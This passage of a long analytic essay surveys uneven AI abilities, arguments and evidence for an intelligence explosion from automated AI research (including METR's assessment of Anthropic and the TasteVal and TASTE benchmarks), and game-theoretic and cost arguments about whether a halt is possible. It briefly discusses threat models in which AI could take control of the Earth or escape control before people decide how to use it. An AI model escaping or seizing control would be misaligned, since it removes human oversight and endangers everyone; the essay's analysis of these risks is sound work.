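Epoch AI also found a weaker second factor, which may reflect separate investment in particular abilities. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and at multi-step tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the factor was barely distinguishable from noise, and the models were from 2024 and 2025.

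Zhu's results mostly count against the idea that tests of paid work need abilities of their own. Four of his tests imitate professional work or the use of tools over many steps. When he predicted each of them from the other eleven tests, a single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' small advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. The eleven tests always included the other three of these four, which probably made prediction easier.

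The common factor is good evidence against separate specialists, since it comes from broad models that each attempt many kinds of test. It is weaker evidence that skill in one field carries over to others. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores still follow the common factor on an unusual test that models can't have trained for. Such a test is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

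### Where the weak spots come from

The most popular explanation for this unevenness is that reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that depends on judgement. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also make mistakes when counting the apples in a picture, which is easy to check.

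Uneven training data is another cause. People have written millions of pages about algebra and programming, but very little about the small movements a nurse makes when turning a patient over. Developers can pay to fill these gaps, and Epoch AI reports that they are investing heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. If each field depends on details that can't be worked out from general principles, developers will have to do this for every field.

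Memory may be harder to improve. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, because a model's parameters normally don't change after release. Developers get around this by giving the model a very long text to read or letting it search its notes. Reynolds regards these as ways to fake persistent memory. They work well for a fact such as a customer's address, but less well for a skill that takes months of practice.

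A model that can't store what it learns can't learn much on the job. A new employee learns over time which manager dislikes long emails and which machine jams on wet days. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require little of this knowledge because the client supplies a description and the files, so the index is probably a better measure of how models do on self-contained assignments than of how they would do in permanent jobs.

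Developers can improve checkable tasks and data one field at a time, which would keep progress uneven. But memory affects nearly every job, so a method that let models learn reliably from experience could improve their performance in many of their weakest fields at once. This is the best reason to doubt that models will continue to lag for long in fields such as management.

### Are the gaps closing?

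The gap between AI and people is closing in most fields where anyone measures it. But from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the gap between AI's own best and worst abilities grew from eight points to ten, the most that the scale allows. Three of the four abilities that had started at zero improved a lot, as one would expect if AI were becoming more uniform, but the fourth, memory storage, stayed at zero.

METR's 2025 figures suggest that AI's ability to use computers stayed about two years behind its programming ability, and that its driving ability fell further behind. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen very fast, but so has performance in mathematics, and there is no common unit for comparing the two gains. On this evidence, AI is overtaking people in one field after another, as we would expect from a general system with uneven abilities.

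Uneven progress by a single model can still look sudden. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a model does nine perfectly but fails the tenth half the time. Improving only at that step could raise the share of jobs it completes from 50% to nearly 100%. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects may have happened this way.

### Uneven compared with whom?

Critics of the word "jagged" say it only means "unlike humans". Most adults can follow a map but can't answer a graduate-level chemistry question, while many models can answer the question but can't follow the map. If we judged people against these models, we would call people jagged. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that humans aren't general supports this view.

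That is true, but the unevenness still matters because people designed jobs, offices and laws around human abilities. A typical job combines things that people find hard with things they find too easy to mention. An accountant has to understand tax law and remember what the client said last week. A machine that can do only the first may be an excellent tool, but it can't take over the job.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that people leave out of "intelligence" whatever machines have already mastered, such as rapid calculation and perfect recall. Humans dominate other animals even though chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits can distinguish sounds more finely. An AI could likewise be superintelligent while people still beat it at some things.

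In the version Asia Times published, Smith bets that today's AI could take control of the Earth if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of everything needed to produce more AI. He admits he might be wrong about today's AI, but thinks the claim will be true in three or four years.

Smith is right that an AI could be very powerful without being better than people at everything. But long-term memory, one of the things he would add, is a basic cognitive ability, so a system without it isn't superintelligent by the usual definition, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

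In a later essay on his blog Noahpinion, Smith asks why the world has changed so little. Employment hasn't been disrupted much, and productivity growth has been robust but not amazing. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence arrived without most people noticing because it was "kind of incremental". The example of the ten-step job suggests another explanation, that AI can be superhuman at most of the steps while employers still need someone for the rest.

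## Would superhuman AI research bring every other domain with it?

Unlike a program that is superhuman at chess, one that is superhuman at AI research might do a great deal for medicine and law, because it would produce better AI, which every other field can use. Many people who expect superintelligence soon rely on this possibility. They can accept that AI's abilities are uneven today and still expect the remaining fields to follow quickly once AI takes over AI research.

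### One machine, many tools

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

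Good started with a machine that is already better than people at everything, but his argument requires only one that is better at designing machines. Each machine must also be much better than the last, or much quicker to design. If each generation took ten years and was only 1% better than the last, the result would not be an intelligence explosion.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, how sudden the process would be. Yudkowsky expected one general leap. He argued that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. Evolution never gave people a separate talent for rocketry, and a fairly modest general improvement opened up thousands of fields together. He thought a program that could rewrite its own design might make a similar leap in weeks or even hours, and that the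 small project that owned it could outstrip the rest of the world.

Hanson thought that competence consists mostly of a vast number of small, specialised improvements, which people across the economy discover, sell and copy. He imagined a company that could use its tools to make even better tools. It would still have to buy most of what it needed from other firms, which would be improving too, so it probably wouldn't outpace them all, and AI would advance at the pace of a whole industry.

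Hanson and Yudkowsky have both been partly right. As Genewein and colleagues note, the gains from better algorithms over the past decade came largely from many small changes, and only a few were breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. That fits Hanson's view, as does the fact that no small project has raced ahead of everyone else. But the small changes went into broad models that can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which looks more like the general improvement Yudkowsky described than a collection of separate skills.

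The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a third possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research already consists of separate jobs, such as collecting data, proposing designs, training models and testing them. Companies can automate each job with its own tool, and people can use these tools to build better ones without any tool redesigning itself. This would produce a growing range of AI services for tasks such as translation, drug design and legal research, along with a service that develops new ones on request. Together they could do anything people wanted done, but no single agent would have all those abilities or any long-term goals of its own.

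If Drexler is right, superhuman AI research would bring the other domains with it, but they would arrive as separate products. Customers may not want separate products, though. Someone who runs a business through forty services has to define every task and pass the results from one service to the next, and might pay for a single agent that does everything. Drexler showed that rapid progress doesn't require such an agent, but someone may still build one.

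### When progress feeds on itself

An equation adapted from the work of the economist Charles Jones makes the idea of an explosion more exact:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, which we can think of as how much a fixed set of computers can achieve. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up improvement. Doubling the effort makes software improve twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out.

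While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. If AI does the research, better software amounts to more researchers or better ones. Suppose R grows in proportion to A. Then

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

and the growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β. In the table, software quality takes a year to double the first time.

| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
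|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

The middle row is ordinary exponential growth. In the top row, the waits between doublings shrink so quickly that they never total more than about 41 months, by which time software quality would have to be infinite, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and say that in finite systems something usually slows it long before the infinite point, bending the curve into an S. AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows where the curve would bend.

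A shortage of computing power lowers λ. Researchers test their ideas on the same expensive chips that companies use to train and sell models. Suppose that labour L and computing power C matter equally, so that research effort is R = L^½ · C^½. If AI multiplies the labour by 100 and the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises only tenfold. The effective value of λ is then half what it would be if both grew together. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, progress would accelerate, but halving λ to 0.4 would put it below β, and progress would slow down.

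Slow experiments can impose a stricter limit. If a project alternates ten days of thinking and coding with ten days of waiting for a model to train, researchers who could think and code infinitely fast would still need half the original time to finish it.

These limits are somewhat flexible. Better algorithms let the same experiment run on fewer chips, and better judgement lets researchers skip experiments that would teach them nothing. Companies also keep buying hardware, so research effort can grow quickly even if λ is less than β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI workers companies can run is growing about 25-fold a year, 2.5-fold from extra hardware and tenfold from greater efficiency. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI did as much research as people do, total effort would begin to grow far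 faster than it ever has, at least until companies could no longer afford or power the hardware.

### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

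The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

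METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had helped in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed. AI was not yet making major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

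Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone would need to work out whether λ exceeds β. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public has to take this on trust. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

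Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

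### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Researchers must be working much more than twice as fast if AI has doubled the pace of progress, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
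2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because people voted with emoji and had not thought about the answer for long. The agreement with Cotra's figure may be a coincidence, as her estimate depends on several rough assumptions.

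If both figures are roughly right, though, Anthropic's researchers do ten times as much work while the models improve only twice as fast, so the shortage of computing power already matters a great deal.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The evidence for compounding is much weaker than the evidence for acceleration. A growth rate that doubles and then stays constant gives faster exponential growth, as in the middle row of the table, whereas an explosion needs a rate that keeps rising. It is hard to tell the two apart from one year of benchmark scores. Cotra's third step counts in favour of compounding, because a company that keeps up the faster pace must be getting more and more help from AI just to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

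METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so we can't use it to judge whether AI is getting better at management or nursing sooner than it otherwise would.

### Choosing experiments

When computing power is scarce, a researcher who chooses experiments well gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use a single high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The study also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

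Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, typically reaching a comparable score with less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because efficiency depends on how soon a model reaches a score that the experts also reached, while the final score depends on how much it improves overall. A model that matched the experts quickly and then barely improved would save a company a lot of computing power, but it wouldn't discover much that the experts had missed.

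The models also didn't invent any methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found that all their components were already in the published literature. Most solutions either adjusted the settings of known methods or combined known methods in new ways. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the problems may not have required any. An intelligence explosion might require inventions once companies had exhausted the gains from combining existing methods.

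All eight problems had a clear score that took minutes to compute. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that hid the scoring method, so the model had to decide what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. But real research often lacks a reliable score, and we would expect a drop from a model that had learned mainly from checkable tasks.

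TasteVal also allows a small test of Drexler's idea that separate tools can do the work of a single agent. Efficiency was 0.84 when Claude Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and a separate copy wrote the code, and 0.80 when one agent did both, a difference well within the margin of error. Splitting the work cost nearly twice as much, though, which gives companies a reason to prefer the single agent.

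### Choosing what to study

TasteVal supplied the problems, but a research director has to decide which problems to fund. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this with TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals. A model reads two proposals and picks the better one, and its score is the share of 92 pairs on which it agrees with the experts. Anthropic explains that some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, so a poor choice at the start can waste a lot of time.

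The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that a human expert would do so 77% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The test had only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on the model's score is about plus or minus ten points. The model was therefore clearly worse than the experts and perhaps only slightly better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

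Models improved rapidly on most other tests over the same months. If AI had a single general ability that improved every skill, scores on TASTE should have risen too. However, TASTE compares models' judgements with experts' opinions, and the experts agreed very little until they had discussed the proposals. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were better, so a model with excellent but unusual judgement could score badly, though it would be odd for several models to have such judgement.

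AI is therefore ahead of experts at the part of AI research where results come back quickly and are scored, but apparently behind them at choosing problems. People can make up for this by choosing the problems themselves, roughly as Anthropic's researchers do now. The research would then speed up without becoming fully automatic, and human judgement would eventually become another bottleneck.

### How much would the other fields speed up?

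A made-up example shows how much an acceleration could change. Suppose there are ten domains, and AI passes human level in each at a date drawn at random, independently of the others, from the 20 years between 2024 and 2044. On average, ten random dates divide a period into eleven equal gaps, so the expected date for domain number k is

2024 + 20k/11

which puts the first at about 2026 and the last at about 2042. Now suppose that AI takes over AI research in 2030 and that every remaining wait becomes five times shorter. The last domain was about 12.2 years away, so it now arrives after 2.4 years.

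| Domain to fall | Steady progress | Waits cut to a fifth from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2026 | 2026 |
| Fourth | 2031 | 2030 |
| Seventh | 2037 | 2031 |
| Tenth | 2042 | 2032 |

In the second case, AI overtakes people in seven of the ten domains within a span of about two and a half years. This would still happen one field at a time, but it would feel much like a single leap to anyone living through it. Gradual progress before 2030 would have given little warning.

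The result depends on every domain speeding up equally. If two of the ten did not speed up at all, AI would become superhuman in the last domain in about 2038 on average. Superhuman AI research would then bring superintelligence forward by four years instead of ten, and people would spend most of the 2030s with machines that were superhuman in nearly every other domain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, but that mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Superhuman AI research could therefore widen the gaps between fields in the short term, because the fields that gain most are largely the ones where AI is already strong.

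Genewein and colleagues describe other frictions that would affect every field. Each further gain in ability might require ten times more effective compute than the last, in which case even exponential growth in computing would give only steady progress. Investors can't keep multiplying their spending by 2.5 every year indefinitely. Developers may run out of good training data, though models could generate some by practicing in simulations or the real world. The most advanced models might be so expensive to run that companies could afford few copies, which would weaken the argument that AI researchers will soon outnumber human ones. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an open question and don't rule out continued acceleration.

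### Fields that move at their own speed

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that progress in AI research would carry over easily to other domains. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around them, and better motors would not have sped up those changes much.

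Much of their argument is about how quickly people adopt AI, which is separate from what AI can do. If a machine could judge court cases better than any human in 2030, it would count towards superintelligence in 2030, even if no court used one until 2060.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. A developer of self-driving cars has to put them on real roads to find out where they fail, and can add more only as fast as is safe. They also cite a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Better research inside the company would not have revealed this problem without data from hospitals.

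This is a serious objection to the idea that every field would follow within a year or two, but a less persuasive reason to think that some fields will take decades. People learn these jobs from much less experience than today's models need. A nurse, for example, becomes competent after a few years of training. If automated research found a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do, a thousand copies of a model could spend a few months in different hospitals, if the hospitals allowed it, and combine what they had learned. Progress in the slow fields therefore depends less on how fast AI research goes than on whether it solves efficient learning and the related problem of memory. The solutions in TasteVal recombined known methods, so they are little evidence either way.

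Slow experiments delay people as much as they delay AI. A five-year drug trial takes five years no matter who runs it, so an AI could be better than any human team at developing drugs and still bring out new ones slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's distinction between fast and slow fields is mainly about how quickly discoveries would come, so it doesn't imply that people would remain better than AI in the slow fields.

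### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by about two decades, largely because forecasters give different weight to this feedback loop. The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, represents the loop explicitly and gave a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's faster trend into the model, the date moved to late 2028, and the probability that better choice of experiments could sustain an explosion on its own rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that skill at tasks that run on one chip and have a clear score improves at the same rate as skill at running a frontier company's research.

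The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events) on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Allowing for doubt that it will happen by 2100 would make both dates later.

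The institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment and TasteVal appeared, and some panelists might now give earlier dates. METR's findings surprised several specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The question's wording also leads to later answers. Outperforming nine in ten professionals is a far lower standard than superintelligence, but AI must meet it in every occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation to meet it. Someone who expected AI to overtake nearly all programmers in 2027, accountants in 2031 and head teachers in 2050 would have to answer 2050.

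## Why do people say that superintelligence cannot be stopped?

Forecasts like these assume that developers will keep going. Many people think that nothing could make them stop, but their reasons differ, and a good answer to one often doesn't address the others.

### Whatever can be invented will be

The most general argument applies to every technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called it the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. Suppose governments stopped funding AI but went on funding everything else. Chips, mathematics and brain science would keep improving until someone found an indirect route to machine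 intelligence, or until the direct route became so easy that a tiny effort would suffice.

Bostrom didn't claim to have proved this conjecture. A technology might be physically possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop. People might also never develop a technology that they could have developed, even while other research continued. Advocates of a halt want the second outcome for superintelligence, and the conjecture is only a guess that it won't happen.

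The conjecture also includes no date. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", meaning that something will happen within n years. Over a long enough period almost anything is inevitable, including human extinction, but nobody concludes that we should bring it about now. Superintelligence could be 1,000-inevitable without being 10-inevitable, and only 10-inevitability would make a halt pointless for people now alive.

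Bostrom also points out that people can obtain a capability and not use it. This is less reassuring for superintelligence than for weapons. A government can store a bomb without using it, but many people who fear superintelligence think it could escape control before anyone decided what to do with it.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because each invention depends on earlier ones and somebody usually makes it soon after it becomes possible. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same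 way of smelting aluminium. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

This is good evidence that inventors are replaceable, so a single company that gave up AI would probably change very little. It is much weaker evidence about a halt that applied to everyone, because nobody in 1876 was trying to prevent the telephone.

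Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have given up some technologies, but think this happened only where a good substitute existed or the advantages were slow to arrive. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that nothing could refute this theory, since its defenders can always decide afterwards that an abandoned technology offered no decisive advantage. The Aztecs, for example, knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but hardly used it to move goods. Drago adds that the AI boom owes a lot to choices that profit didn't require, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer and the billion dollars that donors gave OpenAI without expecting a return. Jan Kulveit, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that humanity may get better at acting together, in which case its past failures are a poor guide.

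Even Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology. A twenty-year delay would be enough for someone who thinks that twenty more years of research would make superintelligence safe.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Stopping alone might do more harm than good if a rival carried on. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower AI development, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not cooperate with China while America was so far ahead (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He has also said that working with President Xi Jinping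 on governing AI would harm American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

Amodei worries about the same rival but wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He repeated both points when he rejected a pause in November, and added that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

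Whether rivalry rules out a halt depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 because it dominates the other, which gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, since neither gains an advantage and both have spent resources on the attempt. The table lists A's payoff first.

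| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

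Suppose a race also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both countries, and that each would lose 20 if it happened. Each then has an expected loss of 2 from catastrophe whenever anyone races.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does best by holding if B holds, but still does best by racing if B races. So if both countries are holding, or both are racing, neither has a reason to change. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The obstacle to a halt is then each side's fear that the other will race, and a treaty that both could verify might reduce that fear.

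The bigger the shared loss, the less trust a country needs. Call the loss L, and let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will hold. On average A gets 3p + 1 − L by racing and 3p − (1 − p)L by holding. Holding is the better choice when

p > 1/L

With a loss of 2, A should hold only if it thinks B is more likely to hold than to race. With a loss of 10, A should hold if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that B will hold. If the loss is 1 or less, A should race however much it trusts B.

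*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion from a model in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms every player equally. The shared harm cancels out of each player's decision about when to move, so a greater danger doesn't make anybody wait longer. The right-hand column of the second table shows a similar cancellation. If B is going to race, A suffers the loss of 2 whatever it does, and racing is still better by 1. But the cancellation depends on somebody racing. When both countries can go on holding, the one that starts a race causes a loss that neither would otherwise have suffered.

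A second reckless project might also add its own danger. If each racer adds a loss of 2, two racers get −3 each, while a country that holds while the other races gets −2. Holding is then best whatever the other side does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that above some level of risk, self-interest alone would lead states to pause.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the same question for two profit-maximising companies, each of which can choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. Pacing becomes easier to sustain if safety research moves faster, if the danger is greater, or if the companies care more about distant profits. But racing at full speed remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

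Rivalry makes a halt hopeless only if the shared loss is small or the two sides distrust each other too much. Trump has compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, which amounts to assuming that the shared loss is close to zero. On that assumption, his conclusion follows. His claim that the US has a large lead is a weaker reason for refusing to slow down, because a country that is far ahead can slow down for a while and stay ahead.

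Xi Jinping seems more willing than Trump to take the danger seriously. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi's position. That counts against the assumption that China would race no matter what the United States did, though a country that is behind has an obvious motive for asking the country ahead to slow down.

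### How a race makes developers careless

Rivalry can also affect how carefully people build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

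A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

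s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table applies the model with µ = 1, a low value at which cutting corners is an effective way to get ahead.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
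| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and, less obviously, when they know more about one another's progress. Once everybody knows who is ahead, the leading team takes only the precautions that its lead over the runner-up allows, and it drops most of them if a rival is close behind. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a race with an agreement, because the parties would need information about one another to check that they were all keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

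The model gives no team the option of not building AI, so it can't show whether a race is avoidable. It also ends with the first success, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and can learn from small failures. But it implies that fewer competitors or less hostility between them would usually make a race safer, even if nobody could stop it.

### The falling price of a training run

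Few organisations can pay for a billion-dollar training run, which ought to make a halt easier to enforce. The trouble is that the price of any given result falls very fast. At the rates behind Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute, 1.5-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms, the same result becomes 4.5 times cheaper every year. After four years, a run that cost $1 billion would cost

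$1 billion / 4.5⁴ ≈ $2.4 million

Thousands of companies could afford that, and so could some individuals. An authority that began by monitoring a handful of data centres would eventually have to monitor much of the computer industry. The cost could fall even faster. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, and at that rate the run would cost about $150,000 after four years.

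However, these rates come from a world where people are trying hard to raise them. Chipmakers sell to AI companies with enormous budgets, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on huge numbers of chips. A halt that restricted AI research and chip production would slow progress in both chips and algorithms. The figures below for a slower world are invented, but they show how much difference a halt could make.

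| What happens during the halt | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after 4 years | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 4.5-fold | $2.4 million | $290 |
| Hardware stops improving, algorithms continue | 3-fold | $12 million | $17,000 |
| Algorithms stop improving, hardware continues | 1.5-fold | $198 million | $17 million |
| Both slow, to 1.1-fold and 1.3-fold | 1.43-fold | $239 million | $28 million |

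The $290 figure is unlikely to be accurate, because trends rarely continue unchanged for that long. Comparing the rows is more useful. If both trends slowed as in the last row, the price would take nearly 17 years, instead of four, to reach $2.4 million. A halt that only stopped chips from improving would delay the fall much less, because better algorithms account for most of it. This makes an effective halt harder to design, since a chip factory is much easier to find than a researcher with a good idea, though the researcher needs chips to test it.

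The calculation also applies only to results that somebody has already achieved. If nobody has built superintelligence when a halt begins, falling prices will make that year's models cheap to build, but developers would still have to work out how to build a better one. More advanced systems may also need far more computing power, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so the first superintelligence could be too expensive for small groups long after they can afford today's models. A long halt would still need increasingly strict limits to remain effective.

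### Money and demand

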